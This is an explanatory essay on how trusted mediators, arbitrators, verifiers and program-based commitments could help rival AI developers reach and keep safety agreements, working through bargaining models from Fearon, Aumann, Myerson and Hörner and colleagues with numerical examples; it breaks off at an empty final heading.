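# Trusted mediators and safety agreements between rival AI developers

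## Why rivals who would gain from an agreement can fail to reach one

In a safety agreement between AI developers, companies or states that compete to build advanced AI accept common limits, for example on how fast they train more capable models or on the tests a model must pass before release. Competitors can fail to agree on such limits even when each of them would prefer the limits to an unrestrained race. Economists and political scientists have long studied failures of this kind in wars, strikes and lawsuits. Some of their work examines what a neutral third party can contribute when rivals do not trust each other, and whether it needs any power to do so.

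This became a practical problem for AI developers in 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. According to Quartz, Anthropic had said in June that it wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed slowing down.

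### Why a bargain should exist

When two states fight a war, they end up with a division of what they fought over that both would have done better to agree on beforehand, avoiding the losses from fighting. Fearon (1995) built a theory on this observation in *Rationalist explanations for war*. He asked why, if war always brings losses, rational leaders fail to find a settlement that would avoid them.

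In his illustration, two players can divide $100 in any way they agree on, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that leaves each of them more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the probability that side A wins, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. If neither side seeks or avoids risk for its own sake, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This range is *c*A + *c*B wide, so a costlier conflict leaves more room for a deal.

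Rival AI developers would gain from an agreement to slow down if they expect the race to harm them in ways a slower pace would prevent, such as by causing a serious accident. Zuckerberg objects that each company already has the incentive and the ability to move only as fast as it can train its models safely. On that view, an agreement would add little.

Fearon found three coherent reasons why rational leaders might miss a bargain that would leave both sides better off. One side may hold private information and have a motive to misstate it. One side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Or the prize may be impossible to divide, such as a throne with two claimants. He thought this last reason the least compelling, since side payments or taking turns can divide almost anything. It matters little for AI, where the parties can adjust pace, computing power and testing by degrees. But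 a side may also be unable to see what the other does after signing, an obstacle that is not on Fearon's list and matters a great deal for AI.

### Private information and the motive to misstate it

Disagreement about strength can eliminate the bargaining range. If each player in the $100 game feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives each of them $80. Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same evidence would not disagree in this way, so the disagreement has to come from private information, which one side has about itself and the other lacks. For example, a developer may know how far ahead it is, counting its unreleased models, when its rival does not.

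Hidden facts can block an agreement because a weak side gains by claiming to be strong. Without that incentive, the side that knows the facts could simply disclose them. A small example shows how this happens and introduces most of the vocabulary needed for the theory of mediation.

Suppose two developers negotiate over a fixed budget of computing power worth 100. If talks fail, they race, and the race wastes 20. Each developer is equally likely to be strong (close to a breakthrough) or weak, and only that developer knows which. Game theorists call this hidden attribute its *type*. If two developers of the same type race, each ends up with 40. If a strong developer races a weak one, the strong one ends up with 70 and the weak one with 10. The numbers are invented, but the structure comes from *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015), which models two disputants contesting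 a prize that conflict would shrink.

If each developer's strength were public, there would always be a deal that left both better off than a race. Two evenly matched developers could take 50 each, instead of the 40 each would get by racing. A strong developer could take 75 and leave 25 for a weak one.

Suppose each developer now announces its type, and the division depends on what they announce. These announcements are *cheap talk*: messages that take no resources to send and that nobody can check. A weak developer that expects its rival to be honest gets 50 against a weak rival and 25 against a strong one if it tells the truth, an average of 37.5. If it claims to be strong, it gets 75 and 50, an average of 62.5, so it will claim to be strong. The rival can do the same arithmetic, so it learns nothing from the claim, even when the claim is true.

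Always splitting the budget equally, whatever the two developers announce, would not work. A strong developer expects (70 + 40) / 2 = 55 from a race, so it would turn down 50. Because both might be strong, a fixed split would have to give each at least 55, or 110 in total, and the budget is only 100.

Any workable agreement has to meet two conditions, and each scheme breaks one of them. The *participation constraint* requires that each side do at least as well inside the agreement as outside it, which here means an expected 55 for a strong developer and 25 for a weak one. The *incentive constraint* requires that each side do at least as well by reporting truthfully, or by following a recommendation, as by deviating. An equal split gives nobody a reason to lie, but it breaks the participation constraint because strong developers do better outside the agreement. A split based on announcements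 would satisfy strong developers if everyone were honest, but weak developers gain by lying, which breaks the incentive constraint.

Fearon reached a similar conclusion in a model where one state can announce what it would fight for before the other makes its demand. If the state can announce anything without penalty, its rival makes the same demand whatever it hears (leaving aside cases where it chooses at random), and the risk of war doesn't change. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

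Fearon himself noted that cheap talk can matter in some bargaining, for instance by showing that a party is willing to negotiate seriously, and that parties who meet often enough may build reputations for honesty. A side can also make its claim believable by taking a step that a weaker side would hesitate to take, as a state does when it mobilises troops. But such signals can cause the conflict the parties wanted to avoid. A developer could prove its lead by releasing its most capable model, and its rivals would probably respond by speeding up.

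Sometimes disclosing an advantage would destroy it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It could not persuade the Russians that they were overconfident, partly because they had no reason to believe what it said about its own forces, and partly because explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. A developer whose lead rests on a secret training method is in much the same position, because the most convincing proof of the lead would reveal the method to its competitors.

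### Commitment problems

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fail to agree if both know that one of them would later gain by breaking its promise. This is called a *commitment problem*. In AI, the typical worry is that a developer that has slowed down will return to full speed when it would gain the most from doing so.

Fearon's main example is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, indefinitely, and each values a payoff one period later at 90% of the same payoff now, so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state has a 50% chance of winning a war fought now and an 80% chance of winning one fought in any later period. War would reduce the declining state's total payoff by 1. These figures are again illustrative inputs to Fearon's formula.

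The declining state can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the entire prize in the first period, because from the second period on the rival will use its new strength to demand 90%. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A permanent split of 55 to 45 in the rising state's favour would give that state 5.5 and the declining one 4.5, more than either would get from war. The rising state would promise this split today, but it cannot make the promise believable because it will be able to get more in the next period.

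Better information would not help in this example, because no one lies or misjudges anyone's motives. The parties have no way to hold the stronger one to its word later. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei gave this as his reason for not simply slowing down. He said, in a session transcribed by the World Economic Forum, that it is very hard to have an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down when geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology. Promises that a company makes only to itself are even weaker. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, noted that Anthropic once pledged internally to stop development if it became too dangerous, and later retreated from that pledge. Anthropic attributed the change to a regulatory climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution.

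### Conduct that nobody can observe

Private information concerns facts about a side, such as its strength. A separate problem is that a side's partners may be unable to see what it does once the agreement is in force. An AI developer could, for example, train a model in secret. Anthropic wrote in its June post that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," that their inputs are general-purpose, and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous.

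Hidden conduct undermines agreements even when nobody cheats. A developer that keeps its word cannot show that it has, so its rivals have reason to hedge with secret training runs. The usual defence against broken promises, responding in kind, also fails because a developer cannot respond to a training run it does not know about.

### The prisoner's dilemma and what it leaves out

Commentators often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* did in July 2026. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Suppose each developer gets 3 points if both pace themselves (deliberately limit how fast capabilities advance without stopping development), 1 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if it paces alone. By racing,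 a developer gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race, and each gets 1 instead of 3.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players know the payoffs and know that mutual pacing would be better. A mediator who spoke with each side privately would therefore learn nothing useful, and if the mediator recommended pacing, each player would still gain by ignoring the advice. The problem is purely one of commitment, and the remedy is to change the payoff from defecting. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who need an effective sheriff to keep the peace because each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

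Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes keep an agreement without an outside enforcer, because each can cooperate as long as the other does and punish any defection it sees. This fails in a gunfight, because the one who gets shot has no later round in which to retaliate. How far AI developers face the same problem depends on whether a lost lead can be recovered. If a rival gains a few months by cheating, detection and a matching response may deter it. But if the first developer to automate its own research gains a permanent lead, as some at these companies fear, nobody can punish a breach discovered late.

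It is also unclear whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, pacing becomes the best reply to a rival that paces. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt. The players' problem is assurance, since each will cooperate if it is confident that the other will. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 exchange in which Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so," as a player in a stag hunt would. Fearon doubted that a handful of states would have much trouble with a pure stag hunt, since they could simply talk.

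Even a company that intends to race benefits when its rivals slow down, so it has every reason to say that it would pace if they did. Only the company knows which game it believes it is playing, and its public endorsement of pacing is weak evidence of what it believes. Steps that would badly hurt a company secretly planning to race are stronger evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. These evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

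### Four kinds of third party

"Mediation" in everyday speech covers several jobs that deal with different obstacles. The terms below have fixed meanings throughout.

| Role | What it does | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Hears each side in confidence and makes recommendations that nobody has to follow | Private information |
| Facilitator | Hosts or relays talks but keeps nothing confidential from either side | Poor contact or coordination; none of the three obstacles above |
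| Arbitrator | Makes a decision that the sides must accept | Commitment problems |
| Verifier | Checks whether a side's claims are true or its promises kept; may be a person, an organisation or a technical system | Unobserved conduct, and private information that someone can check |

A facilitator can get the players in a stag hunt to cooperate by bringing them into one room. This does little for the two developers dividing their computing budget, because whatever a weak developer admits to the facilitator reaches its rival, and it still gains by claiming to be strong. A mediator, unlike a facilitator, keeps what each party says confidential. The familiar model is Henry Kissinger's shuttle diplomacy in the Middle East in the early 1970s, in which he met the parties separately.

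An arbitrator enforces an agreement by punishing whoever breaks it. A court or regulator can do this for companies, but sovereign states recognise no authority that could do it for them. Even an effective arbitrator can punish only the breaches that are discovered, so an agreement on AI training would also need a verifier. A verifier can't compel compliance, so exposing a breach deters cheating only if the other side can still respond in a way that hurts the cheater.

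Verification can also deal with private information directly, by confirming that a developer is as strong as it claims. But the developer must then let someone inspect what it most wants to hide, and Japan would have had good reason to refuse such an inspection in 1904. A mediator asks for less, because it relies on what the parties choose to tell it and cannot check what they say. Even so, Hörner and colleagues proved that, in their model, a mediator who can only make recommendations, but can credibly threaten to walk away, prevents conflict as often as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

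## Theory: how a mediator without power can widen the set of agreements

A mediator's non-binding recommendation can still change what rivals do, because each can infer from it what the other is likely to do. This works even if the mediator knows nothing about the rivals. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives an example in which the mediator only draws lots.

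### A mediator that only draws lots

Suppose two developers each choose whether to stay within a limit on capabilities (Hold) or exceed it (Race). The labels are illustrative, and the payoffs come from Aumann's example. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer choosing the row.

| | Other developer Holds | Other developer Races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Race | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

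Game theorists call this game *chicken*. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better to Race if its rival Holds. But if its rival Races, it does better to Hold, because both get nothing if both Race, as might happen if the race ended in disaster.

Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one developer Races and the other Holds, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, which is symmetric, each Holds with probability 2/3. Holding then has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and Racing has the same expected payoff, 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, so neither developer has a reason to change. Both Race one time in nine.

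Now suppose a mediator draws (Hold, Hold), (Hold, Race) or (Race, Hold) with probability 1/3 each, and tells each developer only its own move. A developer that hears "Race" knows that its rival heard "Hold", so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A developer that hears "Hold" knows only that its rival is equally likely to have heard "Hold" or "Race". Holding gives it an expected payoff of (6 + 2) / 2 = 4, while racing gives it (7 + 0) / 2 = 3.5. So both obey, they never both race, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5 on average. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players act on related private signals and none of them gains by ignoring its own.

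The gain vanishes if the mediator announces the whole draw. When (Hold, Hold) comes up, each developer knows that the other will Hold, and switches to Race to get 7 instead of 6. A public announcement can still steer the developers to one of the three Nash equilibria, but none of those has a combined payoff above 28/3, so public announcements can never give both developers more than 14/3. The mediator gets them to 5 each by telling each developer only its own move, so that one that hears "Hold" doesn't know whether its rival will Race.

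By a formula in Forges and Ray (2024), *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, the mediator does best to recommend (Hold, Hold) half the time and each of the other two outcomes a quarter of the time, which gives each developer 5.25. A developer that hears "Hold" is then indifferent between obeying and racing, so the developers would stop obeying if the mediator recommended (Hold, Hold) any more often.

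People seem to notice whether advice is worth taking. In an experiment that Forges and Ray describe, subjects playing the game of chicken followed about 75% of recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not.

### Asking the players for their secrets

The mediator in this example hears nothing from the developers. When a dispute depends on strengths that the developers cannot see in each other, the mediator has to listen to them before it recommends anything. It could do so in one round or twenty, ask broad or narrow questions, and pass on much or little of what it hears. There are too many possible procedures to compare one by one.

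The *revelation principle* makes that unnecessary. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), explains it using a trustworthy mediator to whom each person reports separately and in confidence. Rational people could use such a mediator to reach any outcome they could reach through any other form of communication. The mediator asks each person once for their private information and then privately recommends an action to each, under a plan that makes it best for everyone to report truthfully and do as recommended.

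The proof starts with a procedure in which, in equilibrium, people exaggerate what they know and disregard some of the advice they get. A new mediator asks everyone for the truth, works out the exaggerated report each person would have made, and applies the old procedure to those reports. It then recommends to each person what they would have done after receiving the resulting advice. Anyone who could gain by lying to the new mediator, or by ignoring it, could have gained by the same change of behaviour in the old procedure, which contradicts the assumption that the old behaviour was an equilibrium.

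The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) points out that economists use simplified procedures like this one to find the best achievable result, then translate it into a more realistic institution. For rivals who can only talk, that result is an upper limit, so if the best mediator of this kind cannot bring about an agreement, neither can a longer summit or a better agenda.

The principle can fail under stricter definitions of equilibrium, which also require people to act sensibly after events that the equilibrium rules out (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca 2024, *Interacting mechanisms*). It still holds under these definitions if every combination of types is possible, as in the model of conflict below.

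Myerson gives a small example in which a trader gains by lying to the mediator. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. Each trader's two possible values are equally likely, and only that trader knows which is true. Myerson calls the trader who is more eager to deal weak, so a weak seller has the value of $0 and a weak buyer the value of $100. One natural plan is for the mediator to recommend a price halfway between the two reported values. Under that plan, a weak seller expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming to value the object at $80.

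The mediator has to let some worthwhile trades fail so that traders have no reason to lie. When exactly one trader reports being weak, the mediator recommends a trade only five times in six, at a price equal to the strong trader's own value. When both report being weak, it recommends a trade at $50. A weak seller then expects $33.33 whether it lies or tells the truth, and the traders miss a worthwhile deal one time in twelve. The traders must also report separately, because a weak seller who already knew that the buyer was weak would expect 5/6 × $80 = $66.67 from claiming to be strong, against $50 from telling the truth.

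### The model of conflict

Hörner and colleagues applied this method to disputes in which either side can start a fight. Two sides compete for a prize worth 1, and fighting shrinks it to θ. Each side is strong with probability *q* and weak otherwise. Evenly matched sides each expect θ/2 from a fight. A strong side fighting a weak one expects a share *p* of what is left. That share is worth *p*θ, which is more than half the original prize.

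Two ratios determine the results. One is the odds that a side is strong, λ = *q* / (1 − *q*). The other compares what a strong side gains by fighting a weak rival, instead of splitting equally, with what it loses by fighting a strong one:

γ = (*p*θ − 1/2) / (1/2 − θ/2)

If λ is at least as large as γ, strong rivals are common enough that even a strong side accepts an equal split without talking first. Talking can help only when λ is smaller.

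In the earlier example of two developers dividing a computing budget of 100, γ is 2 and λ is 1. A mediator doesn't help there, since mediation and direct talks both prevent the race three times in four. Suppose instead that a race wastes 30, and that a strong developer racing a weak one takes everything that is left. After a race, two evenly matched developers now get 35 each, and mismatched ones get 70 and 0. Each developer is still equally likely to be strong or weak. This makes θ = 0.7, *p* = 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.2 / 0.15 = 4/3.

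A strong developer expects (70 + 35) / 2 = 52.5 from a race, so it rejects an equal split. If the developers cannot communicate, the best fixed proposal gives one 70 and the other 30. The developer offered 70 always accepts, and the other accepts only if it is weak, so they avoid a race half the time.

### The best result from direct talks

Hörner and colleagues analyse a version of direct talks in which both sides announce their types simultaneously, and a public lottery can then decide whether the talks succeed. The sides can run the lottery themselves, for example by each naming a number at the same time and letting the sum decide.

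In the best honest outcome, the developers get 50 each if both say they are weak. If only one says it is strong, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both say they are strong, they settle at 50 each with probability 1/5 and otherwise race. They therefore avoid a race with probability 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 80%.

The risk of a race deters weak developers from claiming to be strong. A weak developer that tells the truth gets 50 against a weak rival and 30 against a strong one, an average of 40. If it claims to be strong, it gets 70 against a weak rival, but against a strong one it settles for 50 only a fifth of the time and otherwise races and gets nothing. The average is still 40, so it gains nothing by lying. If developers that both claimed to be strong settled more often, weak ones would start to lie.

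### The mediator's scheme

A mediator can raise the chance of avoiding a race to 87.5%. It hears each developer's report in private and then makes a public recommendation, with these probabilities:

| Reports | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 to the strong developer and 30 to the weak one, with probability 5/8; 50 each, with probability 3/8 |
| Both strong | 50 each, with probability 1/2; otherwise the mediator walks away and the developers race |

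Either developer can reject a recommendation and race. For the scheme to work, each must be willing to take part, to report truthfully and to accept whatever the mediator recommends. The next table shows what a developer expects if it complies and the most it can expect if it does not.

| Decision | Complying | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: take part, or race at once | 43.75 | 17.5 |
| Strong: take part, or race at once | 52.5 | 52.5 |
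| Weak: report truthfully, or claim to be strong | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| Strong: report truthfully, or claim to be weak and then race | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Weak: accept 30, or race | 30 | 0 |
| Weak: accept 50, or race | 50 | 25.5 |
| Strong: accept 70, or race | 70 | 70 |
| Strong: accept 50, or race | 50 | 50 |

A weak developer does not raise its expected payoff by lying about its strength. If it is honest, it gets 50 from a weak rival. From a strong rival it gets 30 five times in eight and 50 otherwise, for an average of 37.5. Its overall expected payoff is (50 + 37.5) / 2 = 43.75. If it lies, it expects 5/8 × 70 + 3/8 × 50 = 62.5 from a weak rival. Against a strong rival it gets 50 half the time and loses a race the other half, for an average of 25. Its overall expected payoff is then (62.5 + 25) / 2, which is also 43.75.

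A strong developer that hears "50 each" does not know whether its rival is weak or strong. The chance that the rival is weak and the mediator recommends 50 each is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and the chance that the rival is strong and the mediator recommends 50 each is 1/2 × 1/2 = 4/16. Given the recommendation, the rival is therefore weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. The developer's expected payoff from a race is 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, the same as it gets by accepting.

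Several of these comparisons are ties, which is usual at an optimum because the mediator pushes each constraint to its limit. In the model, an indifferent side complies by assumption.

### Why the mediator sometimes hides weakness

In direct talks, a developer that successfully bluffs against a weak rival always gets 70. Bluffing can be deterred only if developers that both claim to be strong race each other four times in five. With a mediator, a developer that claims strength against a weak rival gets 62.5 on average. Weak developers then gain less from lying, so a lower risk of a race is enough to deter them, and strong pairs can settle half the time instead of a fifth.

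The mediator could not achieve this by openly recommending 62.5, because a strong developer that knew its rival was weak would reject anything below 70. It accepts 50 only because it thinks its rival may be equally strong. Confidentiality also means that a weak developer loses less by admitting its weakness to the mediator, since it still gets an equal share from a strong rival three times in eight.

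Part of weak developers' gain from mediation comes at the expense of strong developers. In the example, strong developers expect 54 from direct talks and 52.5 from the mediator, while weak developers expect 40 and 43.75. A developer that already knows it is ahead therefore has some reason to prefer talking directly. In a working-paper version of their study, Hörner and colleagues considered what happens if both sides must agree to mediation after learning their own strength. They found equilibria in which both always agree and others in which mediation never takes place.

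When a race is very destructive, an agreement must also deter strong developers from pretending to be weak. Suppose a race wastes 40, a strong developer gets 60 against a weak one, and only one developer in four is strong, so that γ is 1/2. A strong developer may then claim to be weak, race if its rival turns out to be weak, and settle if its rival turns out to be strong. In direct talks, the remedy is to give developers that admit their strength more than 60 against a weak rival, but this tempts weak developers to exaggerate their strength. A mediator can instead recommend a split of 60 and 40 to about a quarter of the pairs in which both are weak. A developer that reports weakness and is offered 40 then cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak, so it cannot choose to race only against weak rivals. In this case, mediation raises the chance of avoiding a race from about 94% to 96%.

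### When the mediator does better than direct talks

Hörner and colleagues proved that mediation does strictly better in two situations: when γ is below 1, meaning that conflict is very costly, and when λ lies between γ/2 and γ, meaning that strong sides are neither rare nor very common. If γ is at least 1 and λ is at most γ/2, the mediator can only reproduce the result of direct talks. For a race that wastes 30, as in the main example, their formulas give these chances of avoiding it:

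| Chance that each developer is strong | Direct talks | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 77% |
| 40% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 55% | 78% | 94.5% |

When the chance of facing a strong rival is above about 57%, an equal split satisfies everyone without any communication. Between 40% and 57%, raising that chance makes conflict less likely with a mediator and more likely without one. In the working paper, Hörner and colleagues connect this to the debate about deterrence, noting that a world with more strong states could be safer if mediators handle its crises and more dangerous if states deal with each other directly.

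How far this comparison holds depends on what counts as direct talks. Hörner and colleagues showed that the sides cannot match the mediator by randomising their messages, and their simulations suggest that a second round of talks does not help. They have no proof for longer conversations, and in some other games, unlimited rounds of talk achieve what a few rounds cannot. The mediator's advantage also depends on what the private information concerns. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for mediation in a model where each side has private information about its own cost of fighting, not its chance of winning.

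### Why an arbitrator does no better

An arbitrator can impose a settlement that one side would like to reject. In the example, the arbitrator's best policy is to always give a strong developer 62.5 against a weak one, always settle weak pairs at 50 each, and settle strong pairs at 50 each half the time. Developers then avoid a race 87.5% of the time, the same as with the mediator.

A strong developer has to decide whether to submit to arbitration before it knows its rival's type, so the arbitrator has to offer it at least the 52.5 it expects from racing. Half the time it faces a weak rival and gets 7.5 less than it would by racing, an expected loss of 3.75. A quarter of the time it faces a strong rival and settles, which gives it 15 more than racing would, an expected gain of 3.75. The gain and loss cancel, so strong developers would refuse arbitration if the arbitrator offered them any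 less.

With the mediator, a strong developer gives up the same 3.75 on average, but in a different way. With probability 3/16, it accepts 50 from a rival it could have beaten for 70, and 3/16 × 20 = 3.75. Its average share against weak rivals is 5/8 × 70 + 3/8 × 50 = 62.5, the same as with the arbitrator. Both third parties need the developers to take part willingly and tell the truth. This limits them equally, so the power to impose terms gives the arbitrator no advantage.

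Economists did not expect this result. Hörner and colleagues cite several other settings in which enforcement does help, and they do not rule out that their result depends on having only two types.

### The threat to walk away

The mediator's scheme requires it to give up on half of the pairs in which both developers report being strong, even though it knows that both would rather take 50 each than race for 35. A mediator that cares about preventing races will be tempted to make one more proposal. But if weak developers expect it to make one, they can claim to be strong without fear of a race, and expect (62.5 + 50) / 2 = 56.25 from lying, compared with 43.75 from telling the truth.

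Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator in that position does even worse, because no scheme it could offer would persuade both sides to take part. Real mediators often set deadlines for this reason. The working paper quotes Avi Gil, an architect of the Oslo peace process, who called a deadline "a great but risky tool."

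The sides themselves could also undo the threat. Once the mediator quits, each strong developer can work out that the other is strong too, and the two could then meet and agree on 50 each. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but argue that parties who have just failed with a mediator seldom negotiate again on their own, and that leaders may suffer politically for backing down from a threat. Company executives who can call one another are probably less constrained.

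### Applying the model to AI developers

For two developers unsure how advanced the other is, the prize could be a joint allowance of computing power for training, with each share acting as a cap. Each developer would tell the mediator in confidence how capable its unreleased models were. The mediator would usually recommend a higher cap for a developer that was clearly ahead. Sometimes it would recommend equal caps anyway, and the leader would accept because, as far as it knew, its rival might be just as advanced. This works only if the leader cannot learn its rival's capabilities another way, and product releases or employees who change companies could easily reveal them.

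Hörner and colleagues also assume that once both sides accept a split, they comply with it and do not fight. In their model, an arbitrator can stop a side from rejecting a settlement, which a mediator cannot do, but neither side can accept a settlement and then secretly break it, as a developer could with a hidden training run. The equivalence between mediators and arbitrators is therefore not a reason to do without a verifier.

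Other assumptions also fit AI poorly. With more than two developers, a cap that two of them accept may increase what a third gains by racing, and a recommendation carries information about several rivals at once. The assumption of a single round is just as unrealistic. In an early draft, Hörner and colleagues left out stalemates because including them would require a model that unfolds over time. They also acknowledged that a lasting agreement about a future stream of benefits brings back the commitment problem. Leads in AI can change within months, so developers would need new recommendations regularly, and these would gradually reveal information that a single recommendation keeps hidden.

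If developers are only either weak or strong, the mediator can hide a weak developer among strong ones by choosing a few probabilities. But real leads vary by degrees and along several dimensions, such as algorithms, chips and data. The prize also isn't fixed, because the pace of development affects how much there is to share. A serious accident would also harm people who are not part of the negotiation.

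The scheme can also fail when beliefs differ, because the mediator calculates its probabilities from the chance that each developer is strong, and the model assumes that everyone agrees on that chance. Suppose the chance is 50%, as in the example, but a strong developer thinks its rival has a 55% chance of being weak. When that developer hears "50 each", it values a race at 51.7 and rejects the recommendation. A mediator can guard against such disagreements by recommending 50 to fewer mismatched pairs, but it then has to walk away from strong pairs more often.

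## Theory: mediators that act for the parties, and protocols that replace the mediator

A mediator that only makes recommendations cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma. The game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore allowed players to let the mediator choose their move for them, by a rule it has published in advance. Tennenholtz calls this third party an *action mediator* in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*. Nobody has to use it, but players who do cannot take back that decision, so it has an arbitrator's power over them alone.

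### Handing over the move

Tennenholtz's example is a prisoner's dilemma. In the terms used here, two developers get 4 each if both pace and 1 each if both race. A developer that races alone gets 6 and leaves its rival with 0. The action mediator's rule is to pace for both developers if both delegate, and to race for a developer that delegates alone. This gives each developer a third option:

| | Other delegates | Other paces | Other races |
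|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 4, 4 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Pace | 0, 6 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Race | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer gets a higher payoff from delegating than from pacing. Delegating also gives it 4 rather than the 1 it would get from racing if the rival delegates, and the same payoff as racing otherwise, so it never loses by delegating. If both delegate, neither gains by withdrawing alone, and they cannot both gain by withdrawing together, because no combination of moves gives both more than 4. Tennenholtz calls an outcome that withstands both individual and joint deviations a *strong mediated equilibrium*.

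The rule works because a developer that has delegated never paces while its rival races. To ensure this, the action mediator has to see who has delegated before it moves, and it has to control the move itself. For AI developers, the mediator might be a third party that controls access to the data centres where both train their models. It would need to control all of them, because a developer that handed over its known data centres and trained secretly in another would get 6, and its rival would get 0.

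Both developers racing is still an equilibrium, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval* for mechanisms of this kind. In the table, a developer that is sure its rival will race gets 1 whether it delegates or not. But giving a third party control of a data centre would lower the developer's payoff. Even a small reduction would make racing the better reply to a rival that races, and the choice of whether to delegate would then be a stag hunt.

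Someone also has to write the mediator's rule. Tewolde and colleagues had AI agents propose rules and vote on them before playing four games, including a prisoner's dilemma. On a scale where 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% is the payoff from full cooperation, average payoffs rose from 7% to 70%. However, two weaker models often failed to delegate even when a good rule was available.

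With more than two developers, some might leave the arrangement as a group. In games where all players are in the same position, Tennenholtz reports that an action mediator can secure the highest total payoff and withstand any coalition of up to *k* players, provided that *k*! divides the number of players. This guarantee covers coalitions of two when there are four developers, but not when there are five. With five, whether a mediator can achieve the same result depends on the game.

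A third party that cannot act on the developers' behalf could instead promise them payments. Tennenholtz shows that such promises can bring about an outcome at no cost only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual pacing is not one, so to make pacing each developer's best choice whatever its rival does, the third party would have to pay each developer at least 2 whenever both paced.

### Programs that read each other

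Rivals can get the same result without letting a mediator choose their moves if each can see how the other will decide. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a computer program that chooses its move, and each program can read the other's text. If both developers submit a program that paces when the two texts are identical and races otherwise, both pace and get 4. If one developer submits a different program, its rival races and it gets at most 1. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

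*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that legal contracts work in a similar way, because each party commits itself on condition that the other does. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the idea to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. But bylaws do not show what a company actually does, and a player's program is no better evidence unless the reader knows that the program controls the player's behaviour.

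Seeing each other's programs also leaves open which bargain the players reach. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could get if the others tried to hold its payoff down. That minimum is 1 in this game, so one developer could always pace while the other raced three-quarters of the time. The first developer's expected payoff would be 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the second's would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5.

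A program that paces only against an exact copy of itself will race against one that differs by a harmless comment. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a more robust program that paces with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain until one of them paces, and all the earlier steps copy it, so both programs pace. If the probability is 5%, the chain ends after 20 steps on average. Against this design, a developer whose program always races would expect 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.25, far less than the 4 it could have had.

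### Disclosing a secret only to those who disclose theirs

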